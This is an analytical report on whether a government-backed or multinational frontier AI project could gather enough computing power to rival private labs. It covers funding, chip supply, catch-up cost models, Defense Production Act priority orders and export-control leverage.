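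This limits how fast they can increase their spending more than it threatens the current level. The four spent over $515 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026 and perhaps $120 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Adding their free cash flow suggests that their businesses generate roughly $700 billion a year before investment. They could therefore keep spending at close to the 2026 rate without new loans if they paid shareholders almost nothing. But raising the total to $1 trillion in 2027 would leave a gap of up to $300 billion, less any extra cash their businesses bring in.

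So far, investors have been willing to fill such gaps. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Anthropic raised a similar amount by going public in November, with a base offering of about $81 billion according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from two days before trading began, shows the company itself selling 97% of the shares, so nearly all the money would go to the business rather than to earlier investors. The sale raised about twice the European coalition lab's three-year budget. Suppliers also lend. Forlini reports that the chipmaker Broadcom could provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

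These arrangements make the industry's spending harder to stop but also more fragile. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, on top of $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Such contracts should sustain spending on data centres for some time even if enthusiasm fades. But the labs' income is less certain than their bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its commitments remain, so weaker demand would put great pressure on its margins. A lab in that position might have to cut its next training run to pay for data centres it had already reserved.

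### Would a fall in private investment change the answer?

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure would have to fall by 83% to match the budget in Leicht's plan, and by 98% to match the European plan's. Falls that large seem very unlikely while the companies' other businesses are profitable. Even if their spending halved, it would still be about three times Leicht's budget and at least 27 times the European one.

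A smaller fall in private spending could matter more if the project is competing with individual labs. If Anthropic halved its compute spending from the mid-2026 rate, to about $11 billion a year, the European coalition lab could match it. Chipmakers with unsold stock might offer the project better prices, and data-centre owners would be looking for tenants. With guaranteed public money, the project could then expand while its rivals cut back.

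Even in a slump, private companies would still have the machines they had already bought. Google's servers and networking equipment have a useful life of about six years, so most of what it installed in 2026 would still be running in 2030 even if it bought nothing more. A slump would hurt labs that rely on outside investors more than Google DeepMind, and Alphabet could take over failed labs' capacity before a new public body finished its tender.

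A fall in private AI investment could help governments that had already committed their money, because they could buy cheaply. Governments that had not would be asking their parliaments for tens of billions of dollars a year just as tax receipts were falling and investors were deciding that frontier AI was worth less than they had thought.

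## How much computing power could the project gather, and could better methods make up a shortfall?

A joint project could start by using supercomputers that governments already own. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body through which the European Union and its partners buy supercomputers, reported in January that it had 30,324 AI chips in operation and expected 27,104 more soon. Many of the operating chips are older models, such as the Nvidia A100, which has about a third of an H100's performance, and the AMD MI250X, which has less. The whole fleet therefore probably comes to around 40,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI was using more than 40 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

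Scientists already depend on these machines, and EuroHPC JU had awarded time on them to 2,334 projects by January. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the Commission's competition to train a frontier model, no more than 2.5% of total capacity for one year, or about 1,400 of the operating and expected chips. Leicht proposes taking public supercomputers away from their current users and renting more capacity on the open market, so that the project's researchers have computing power while its own data centres are being built. He estimates the combined cost at about $25 billion.

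EFAI's planned 100 million GPU hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running constantly. If they were H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that xAI used around 4 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, its leading model of early 2025. EFAI would need its entire allowance for almost three years to repeat that run.

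The seven planned AI gigafactories would be much bigger, with about 700,000 chips in total. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about 2.5 H100s each. If the gigafactories used these chips, they would provide about 1.75 million H100 equivalents. Stan reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute.

According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), officials will choose the winning consortia in early 2027, and operations should begin within 18 months. So by the second half of 2028, Europe might have added roughly as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, or somewhat more if the builders install newer chips. Industry will build and run the machines, and governments would not own them. The public sector will buy time on them, mostly with money from an EU budget that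 starts in 2028.

Each site would also be small by American standards. A gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwell chips would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, while SpaceX is aiming for the equivalent of around 1.4 million at Colossus 2, its data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

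### How much compute do middle powers have?

Governments could also try to add private machines in their own countries to the project. In their Oxford blueprint for a middle-power partnership, Abecassis and colleagues counted 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States.

The figures come from an Epoch AI database of known AI chip clusters and add up to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold around 16 million by the end of September 2025, so the database covered less than a tenth of that supply.

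The proportions may be more reliable than the totals. The G7 without the United States held 5.7% of the compute in the sample, and applying that share to 16 million gives about 900,000. This estimate holds only if Epoch AI found clusters in Canada or Italy as reliably as in Texas. Ownership records can't confirm that figure, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of chips to unidentified "Other" customers.

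A project could not easily take over much of this compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies also run data centres in many of the likely member countries, and a project could rent their chips like any other customer. Abecassis and colleagues would accept some renting at the start but want the partnership to move away from foreign-owned machines, because the owners could cut off its access.

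### What if a national project absorbed the private labs?

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, reached a far larger total for one country. They estimated how much compute the US government could gather for a single project by the end of 2027, assuming that it consolidated private companies' AI resources and that spending matched the peak share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They also assumed ample money and political support, so that only physical limits would matter.

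They calculated the size of the training run in two ways. The first started with an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years and set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware. It assumed that chips would become 30% better value each year and would run for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, which gave a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 27 million H100 equivalents and a run of around 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two and is about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3. They judged that the project could find enough electricity.

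Much of the gain would come from merging existing compute. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring future models forward by about a year. Epoch AI's newer figures are broadly consistent with this. In December 2025, the five biggest frontier developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI did.

The study's 27 million H100 equivalents are largely chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold to Microsoft, Meta and other American companies. The estimate therefore doesn't show that a project could outcompete private labs, because it gives the project the chips those labs would have used. A competing project would have to buy chips while private companies were also buying them, which would push up prices, and it might have to wait behind earlier orders. Berg and Ho acknowledge the effect on prices but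 leave it out of their estimate.

Private labs may also outgrow the estimate. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute every year, it would have about 28 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, as much as Berg and Ho imagined for the whole national project. OpenAI itself forecasts less, with "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre power in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, the example Epoch AI uses, it would have roughly 20 million H100 equivalents if chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate.

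### What would a separate project need?

Leicht assumes that the American labs will keep working and that the US government may even try to stop the project. He estimates that the project would need at least 3 million Blackwell-class chips over four years, drawing 5–6 gigawatts. Buying the chips and putting them in secure data centres would cost $275–300 billion, more than half of his $500 billion budget.

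Leicht bases his estimate on the build-out that one major American lab has already scheduled. He lowers the figure because the project would have few users to serve, and raises it because a newcomer would probably need to run more experiments. The price includes a premium for inexperience and for buying in a crowded market. Leicht says he is no expert on data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

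Earlier plans were far smaller. In late 2024, Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, enough in their view to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two Blackwell processors, so the total would have been about 1 million H100 equivalents. Their forecast was quite good, since Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. But Leicht's figure, published less than two years after Reddel and Pataki's, is more than seven times as large as theirs.

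| Who has or would have it | H100 equivalents | When |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's promised hours | 11,400 | For five years |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | about 40,000 | 2026, including expected machines |
| xAI | 615,000 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | December 2025 |
| Seven EU gigafactories | about 1.75 million | Second half of 2028 |
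| Leicht's project | about 7.5 million | After four years |
| Berg and Ho's US national project | 27 million | End of 2027 |

The rows for EFAI, the gigafactories and Leicht's project depend on which chips those projects get. Epoch AI warns that converting different chips into H100 equivalents is approximate, though it works best for training. The estimates for the labs are uncertain too. Google DeepMind, for example, could have anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

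### How much would it cost to catch up?

The leading lab will keep growing while the project builds. Suppose the leader has L H100 equivalents for research and training today, and multiplies that amount by g each year. The project has B dollars for chips and data centres and needs T years to open. One H100 equivalent costs p dollars today, and each year a dollar buys r times as much compute as it did the year before. On opening day,

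project's compute ÷ leader's compute = B ÷ (p × L) × (r ÷ g)^T.

B ÷ (p × L) is the fraction of the leader's research compute that the budget could buy today. The factor (r ÷ g)^T shrinks that fraction for every year of building. To draw level on opening day, the project needs

B = p × L × (g ÷ r)^T.

Most of the values come from Epoch AI, which expects OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again in 2026, to about 7 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, so a project without customers would have to match only half, or about 3.5 million. Recent growth gives g = 4, and Epoch AI reports that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so r = 1.3. Leicht's budget implies a price of about $38,000 per H100 equivalent.

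Matching OpenAI's research compute would cost about $133 billion if the project could open immediately, $410 billion if it took one year to open, and $1.26 trillion if it took two, so the cost roughly triples with each year of delay.

But OpenAI probably can't keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute is growing about threefold a year, so labs that quadruple theirs each year will eventually use most of it. After that, for the labs to keep up that pace, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

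The next table therefore includes slower growth after 2026. It assumes a two-year build, about as long as the gigafactories should take from tender to opening. It also assumes that Leicht's lab spends its whole four-year compute budget by opening day and that the European coalition lab spends all of its €30–35 billion on compute. These two spending assumptions favor the projects. The lag is how long ago the leader had only as much research compute as the project.

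| Leader's growth per year | Leader's research compute after two years | Leicht's lab | European coalition lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 56 million | 23% of the leader's, 13 months behind | 3%, 31 months behind |
| 3 times | 31.5 million | 41%, 10 months behind | 5%, 31 months behind |
| 2 times | 14 million | 92%, less than 2 months behind | 12%, 31 months behind |

The European lab's lag is the same in every row because OpenAI's research probably passed that level of compute in mid-2026, before the slower growth begins. Leicht's lab has a real chance of coming close, but only if the leader slows down a lot. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things go well. On these figures, it would need slower rivals or better methods to do that.

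Taking the lead would cost much more. Forethought proposes a project with at least three times the leader's research compute. Even if the leader's growth slowed to doubling each year, reaching three times its research compute would cost over $900 billion.

If the leader's computing power grew by only 1.3 times a year, as fast as the amount of computing power a dollar buys, the project's budget would buy the same fraction of the leader's compute whenever the project opened.

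### Could better methods replace compute?

Abecassis and colleagues think middle powers need not match American spending, because success also depends on how developers use their resources. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A new training method that reaches the same test score with a third of the operations triples algorithmic efficiency, which benefits a lab about as much as tripling its chips.

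With 23% of the leader's compute, Leicht's lab would need methods about 4.4 times as efficient as the leader's to match it. The European lab, with 3%, would need methods about 34 times as efficient.

In 2024, Ho and other researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the halving time could have been anything from five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, efficiency nearly tripled each year. Their data end before labs began training models to reason at length, so the current rate may be quite different. At the central estimate, the 4.4-fold advantage equals about 17 months of the whole field's progress, and the 34-fold advantage more than three years.

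Better methods could make up a shortfall in computing power only if rivals lacked them. Improvements that everyone adopts raise the project's effective compute and the leader's by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same.

A small lab may not get the full benefit of shared methods. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from the same period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, although the usual estimate for the period was 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with compute. Their results suggest that the same method can help a lab with a lot of compute far more than a lab with little.

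#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, is the best-known example of getting strong results from limited computing power. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU hours and would have cost less than $6 million at rental prices. EFAI's yearly allowance would cover about 35 such runs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so each token took about an eighteenth of the operations it would have taken if the model used all its parameters.

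Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as labs that came close to frontier performance while spending less. Leicht calls the low cost figures for Chinese models "wildly misleading", even if they are correct for the final training run, because a lab also needs compute for experiments, for its own coding agents, and for later phases of training that have become much more expensive since 2025. Epoch AI's accounts of OpenAI support his point about experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

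DeepSeek remains good evidence that clever engineering can keep a lab near the frontier at lower cost, but it is weaker evidence that a lab could take the lead this way. A follower can study the leader's published work and train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation), while the leader has nobody to copy. Leicht also expects distillation to become harder if leading labs stop releasing their best models.

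#### New kinds of AI

Other projects, including EFAI, hope to find a successor to today's language models. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes what appears to be EFAI under an earlier name. The project's early priorities included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results; agents, which carry out tasks on their own; physical AI, such as robots; and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Frontier labs already use reinforcement learning to build agents, and Google DeepMind has built several world models. EFAI won't be the first to work on these subjects, so it would need better ideas about them than its rivals have.

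Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is making a similar bet with €125 million over two years. It will fund new architectures and training methods, but not incremental improvements to existing ones, and hopes to create at least three European frontier labs. At the price implied by Leicht's budget, the whole fund would buy fewer than 4,000 H100 equivalents. That could be enough for many small tests, but a team with a promising result would need much more computing power to find out whether it also worked in a large model.

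LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is working on a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. If this worked, governments might want it for its safety even if it took more compute than an ordinary model. But companies that want AI to carry out tasks might keep buying agents from private labs, so LawZero could succeed scientifically without displacing them.

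Leicht considers LawZero and Ami, a company working on world models, to be long shots. They may not find a new approach, and if they do, it may not be competitive on the most important tasks. He would include such bets in a broad portfolio but wouldn't ask finance ministers to build a frontier project on them. Abecassis and colleagues also want a mixture of many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. They expect most of the cost of the large runs to come from engineering and research.

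### Who would benefit from a breakthrough?

Suppose the European lab discovered a method that made training ten times more efficient. If the leader's compute had been doubling each year, the lab's effective compute would rise from 12% of the leader's to about 118%, putting it ahead. Once the leader adopted the method too, the lab would be back at 12%. If the leader's compute had been quadrupling each year, the same method would raise the lab only from 3% to 29%.

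Leicht thinks a frontier lab with plenty of compute and talent would probably find such a method first. Ideas that work in small models often lose their advantage in large ones, so developers test them at increasing sizes. Dean forecasts that a leading lab will spend 35% of its compute on research experiments in 2027. With 23% of the leader's research compute, Leicht's lab would need more than four times as long to run the same tests.

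Labs can also copy each other quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model the following January, with far less compute than OpenAI had. A richer lab could presumably copy a public project at least as fast. EFAI would make this easier because it plans to practise open science, which would let rivals read how its methods worked.

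Still, the labs with the most compute sometimes overlook important ideas. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit with a fraction of Google's computing power. OpenAI saw sooner than Google how much transformers would improve with scale, and Google had to try to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A public lab willing to pursue an unfashionable idea might also get ahead of labs with more compute. That possibility is part of the Centre for Future Generations' case for a European lab.

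OpenAI could exploit the transformer only because it raised billions of dollars from Microsoft to train larger models. The Centre for Future Generations describes early plans under which the European initiative would hand over the companies it had nurtured once "private capital can take over." If the initiative discovered the transformer's successor, the result would probably be another private frontier lab, competing with American companies whose researchers had read the same papers.

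## Could governments put the project first in line for AI chips?

The United States could probably put a joint project ahead of private buyers, because American companies design and sell most of the leading AI chips. Other governments have much weaker powers to do this, even though the industry depends on machines, factories and memory from their countries. During a shortage, American support could get a project chips that money alone might not secure. Washington might also cut off supply to a project it didn't support.

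### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's leading AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

TSMC then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. This step is called advanced packaging, and the main method is TSMC's CoWoS. Only three companies make HBM in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Server makers combine the packaged chips with networking, power supplies and cooling.

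| Step | Main companies | State with the most direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, and the United States for Micron |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell | Taiwan and the United States |

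American export rules apply more widely than the table suggests, because they also cover many foreign products made with American technology. Washington can use them to stop TSMC from selling chips to particular buyers, but not to order TSMC to make chips.

In late 2026, several steps in AI chip production are short of capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest constraints, and reports that hyperscalers would spend more if they could get the chips. TrendForce (2026) found in April that CoWoS packaging had been in short supply since 2023. It expects the shortage to ease slightly by 2027, as TSMC expands CoWoS capacity by over 60% and customers turn to other packaging firms.

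Memory may stay scarce for longer. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering less advanced memory, or stacks of eight layers instead of 12, for its upcoming Rubin Ultra chip. More wafers or packaging would not be enough to relieve a memory shortage, so a government that wanted more chips would have to expand several industries in several countries.

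A new public buyer would join a long queue, because private buyers reserve supply well ahead. *Inside the AI Bottleneck*, by the electronic components distributor Fusion Worldwide, describes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as sold out through 2026. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company expected $500 billion of business from its two newest chip families by the end of 2026.

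### How a priority-rated order works

A priority-rated order is a purchase order that the law requires a supplier to fill before its other orders. The US government can issue these orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) sets out the procedure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) revised parts of it.

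Of the two ratings, DO takes precedence over ordinary orders, and DX takes precedence over both. Suppose the project sends Dell a DO order for AI servers, with a delivery date. Dell has 15 working days to accept or reject it, or 10 for a DX order. Dell can't reject the order on the grounds that it has already promised the servers to Microsoft, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If Dell can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet.

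Dell must then put the same rating on its chip order to Nvidia, and Nvidia must put it on orders to its own suppliers. If Nvidia can't otherwise deliver on time, it has to divert chips from ordinary customers, even chips that are ready to ship.

Companies that make chips for themselves have a partial exemption. A supplier can refuse a rated order for an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold in that period. Google has started selling its AI chips, so the project could probably claim some of them, but Google might be able to keep the rest for Google DeepMind. A rated order would therefore affect labs that depend on Nvidia more than it would affect Google DeepMind.

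The rules also prevent a buyer from ordering more or earlier than it needs. Buyers need special permission to use a rating for production equipment, which includes costly, long-lived equipment for providing services. AI servers seem to fit that description. A government determined to help the project could grant the permission.

Allocation powers go further, because they let the government make a company set aside capacity for rated orders it has not yet received, or limit how much of a material may go to a particular use. For example, the government could reserve part of Nvidia's output for the project before the project had signed a contract, or limit how many chips went to private frontier training.

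### Would a joint project qualify?

The secretary of defence, energy or homeland security would have to decide that the project was necessary or appropriate for national defence. The definition of national defence is broad, covering weapons, energy, space, and military or infrastructure assistance to other countries. The rules also let authorised foreign governments and international organisations take part in the system, so a joint project would not necessarily have to be an American agency.

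According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting the need in any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market. AI chips could plausibly meet the first condition. To meet the second, the government would have to explain why the project couldn't wait or pay more.

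The Defense Production Act's main powers are also close to expiring. Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, reports that a temporary budget law signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of that law, sets the powers' expiry for the same day. Congress usually renews the Act, but Taxpayers for Common Sense records lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. A project that needs chips every year could hardly rely on powers that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

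A bill now before Congress would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly often, so the condition might not stop a president who wanted to use Title I, but it would make the decision more conspicuous.

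### What has the Act achieved before?

The Pentagon puts priority ratings on roughly 300,000 orders a year. Most attract little attention because defence takes a small part of most suppliers' output. An order for a large share of the world's AI chips would attract much more, because it would take up a large part of its suppliers' output.

COVID-19 vaccines are a closer comparison. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the Act during the pandemic, including to give vaccine-related contracts priority. American vaccine makers got faster access to scarce supplies such as filters and the plastic bags used to grow cells. Manufacturers elsewhere complained that they had to wait. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, who runs the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to allow exports of raw materials. In June the administration withdrew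 the priority ratings from three companies whose vaccines the United States was not yet using, so that other manufacturers could get supplies.

Priority ratings can therefore quickly redirect scarce goods to the buyers who hold them, at the expense of other buyers. They have done less to increase supply. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025) finds that the Act has filled gaps in emergencies but had mixed results in strengthening the defence industry over the long term.

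The best-known uses of the Act in AI have concerned information and models rather than chips. In 2023 Biden used another part of the Act to make developers report their largest training runs. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. These cases suggest that presidents of both parties consider AI a matter of national defence, but neither case required the government to divert chips from one American company to another.

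### What can other governments do?

The United States can use security-of-supply arrangements to ask companies in allied countries to prioritize its orders. The Department of War lists the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea among its partners, but not Taiwan. Companies don't have to take part. Defense and Munitions' *DOD, Republic of Korea Ministry of National Defense enter Security of Supply* describes an arrangement in which firms "voluntarily agree to make every reasonable effort" to help. SK Hynix might help with a modest military order, but it would have good reason to hesitate if helping the project meant disappointing its largest customers.

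The arrangements work in both directions, so a Dutch or Korean ministry could ask for its defence orders to get priority at American companies, though Washington could decline a request it thought would harm its own labs.

The European Union has its own version of rated orders. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, member governments can declare a semiconductor crisis, and the Commission can then order some factories to put certain customers first. These orders override private contracts, but they apply mainly to factories in the EU that have special legal status or public support, and they must serve critical sectors such as health, energy or defence. No European factory makes leading AI chips, so the Commission could secure very few useful chips for the project this way.

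Governments can also use export rules to favour domestic buyers. In 2025 the US Senate approved the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Congress dropped it from the final defence bill that December. The following month, the Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for some sales to China, which requires exporters to certify that they have enough supply for American customers. Rules like these help every domestic buyer, including OpenAI, so they would help a joint project compete with foreign labs but not with American ones.

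### Could the project just order early?

Governments can also make advance purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists. Forethought argues that governments could commit to buying very large numbers of chips at a future date, which would reduce the uncertainty facing Nvidia and TSMC. TSMC is cautious about building factories it might not be able to fill, so a firm order could persuade it to build more. The project would then get chips without taking all of them from other buyers.

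Governments had contracts for Covid vaccines, but the doses did not always arrive on time. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked. Pfizer delivered them later than the government had hoped. The EU ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca for delivery by the end of June 2021 and received about a third of them by then. It sued the company and introduced export controls on vaccines made in Europe. Both buyers also had factories on their own territory, which gave them some protection when supply ran short. A European AI project would not have that protection, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.

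Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president make purchase commitments, but those above $50 million to fix a particular shortfall generally need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the price implied by Leicht's budget, $50 million buys about 1,300 H100 equivalents. The administration has recently been spending the Act's funds on energy, including a gas pipeline described in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

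Hyperscalers also make advance commitments, and much larger ones. The project's commitment would work best if it came several years ahead, before those companies had reserved the new capacity.

### What would a tenth, a third or most of the supply buy?

Epoch AI's figures give a rough estimate of how many chips a rated order could claim. Chipmakers had sold 16 million H100 equivalents by September 2025. If that stock kept tripling each year, it would reach about 21 million at the end of 2025 and 63 million at the end of 2026, so chipmakers would ship around 42 million during 2026. A small part of those 42 million would be Chinese chips, which an American order could not reach.

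Suppose the project had taken 10%, 30% or 60% of that year's supply and every private buyer had lost the same share of its new chips. Without that loss, OpenAI's computing capacity would have grown from 1.74 million H100 equivalents to about 7 million, with half used for research.

| Project's share | Project's chips (H100 equivalents) | Approximate cost ($bn) | OpenAI's total at year-end | OpenAI's delay | Project's chips ÷ OpenAI's research compute |
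|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 million | 95–160 | 6.5 million | less than 1 month | 1.3 |
| 30% | 12.6 million | 290–480 | 5.4 million | 2 months | 4.6 |
| 60% | 25.2 million | 570–960 | 3.8 million | 5 months | 13 |

The higher costs use Leicht's implied price of $38,000 per H100 equivalent. The lower costs use a price calculated by dividing the $957 billion that nine of the largest technology companies will probably invest in 2026 by that year's estimated chip supply. The delay is how much longer OpenAI would need to reach 7 million H100 equivalents if it kept quadrupling its compute every year.

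A tenth of the supply would match OpenAI's research compute. With 30%, the project would exceed the threefold advantage that Forethought wants at minimum, and would get more compute in one year than Leicht's project would buy in four. The difficulty is paying for the chips, because a rated order gives the project priority but no discount. Even the smallest order would cost several times the annual budget of the European coalition lab.

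The labs would lose little if the project got chips first. Giving it 60% of the world's supply would delay OpenAI by only five months if the cuts fell evenly on private buyers, and the labs might shorten that delay by outbidding other users, who get most AI chips. For all five of the largest developers to quadruple their compute in 2026, they would need about 18 million more H100 equivalents. A 30% order would leave private buyers 29 million, which is more than enough, but a 60% order would leave 17 million, slightly too few. All five could grow that fast unless the project ordered more than half the world's supply, and by then almost every other buyer would have nothing.

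The project would also need to keep ordering chips to stay ahead. If it took 30% of the AI chip supply in one year, and the labs replaced the chips they lost by outbidding other buyers, the project would have about 3.6 times OpenAI's research compute. If the project then bought no more chips and OpenAI continued to quadruple its compute each year, OpenAI would catch up in about 11 months.

### What could prevent the chips from arriving?

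An American rated order does not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It could still redirect much of the supply, because Nvidia decides which customers receive the chips TSMC makes for it. The order could give the project chips meant for Microsoft without requiring TSMC to do anything new.

Increasing output would be harder, since the US government can't order TSMC in Taiwan to give Nvidia's wafers priority over Apple's, or SK Hynix to make more memory. TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at its Arizona factory in October 2025, but at that point they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

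Forethought would reduce this problem by making the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members of the project, because the supply chain depends on them. Taiwan could join later, but Forethought thinks China would be more likely to participate if Taiwan were not a founder. That may be sensible diplomacy, but the founders would not include the government with the most direct authority over the factories. Forethought suggests that TSMC and ASML might cooperate anyway if the project greatly increased total demand for chips.

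Customers who lost their chips could sue the supplier, but probably without much success. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages when they obey an order, even if a court later rules the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists this protection among the few sections of the Act that never expire. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a $24.5 million award to Eastern Air Lines, whose jets had arrived late partly because the manufacturer had given priority to military orders for the Vietnam War. Technology companies would be more likely to sue the government, and to lobby Congress while the Act awaited renewal.

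Private buyers would also bid up the price of the remaining chips, and eventually the price the project pays. Smaller companies, universities and hospitals would probably suffer before OpenAI or Google, which could make the project unpopular.

New chipmaking capacity takes years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. For most of its first few years, a project would be taking a share of chips that would have been made anyway. A rated order is therefore most useful early on, and advance commitments later.

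### What if the United States opposed the project?

American export controls would seriously threaten a coalition of middle powers. Leicht thinks the United States could very easily stop the sale of chips, because it already has the legal authority, the supply chain runs through one American company, and American buyers would gladly take the chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped AI chip exports to most countries, including American allies in the EU such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

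Leicht also describes how, in 2026, the United States used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Allies lost access although the dispute had nothing to do with them. He argues that it would be odd for Washington to restrict frontier models while freely selling chips to a project trying to build them abroad.

Nvidia would be the coalition's best hope for getting chips, because it wants many buyers and has influence in Washington. American officials also might not take a European project seriously enough to stop it. But Leicht expects them to worry more if the project starts to succeed, which is also when it would need the most chips.

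He therefore proposes that if the United States cut off chips, the coalition would threaten to withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. The threat is meant to work mainly through Nvidia, which would lose supplies its business depends on and would press the US government to relent. The coalition would ask only to keep buying chips. Forethought mentions similar threats as a way for supply-chain states to bring the United States into a joint project.

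The threat would be strongest if South Korea joined. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, and a cutoff would affect Nvidia within months. But Leicht thinks South Korea and Japan are unlikely to join reliably, partly because they depend on American security guarantees. The coalition he considers most likely is the EU, Canada and Australia, which would have ASML and some materials but no large producer of HBM.

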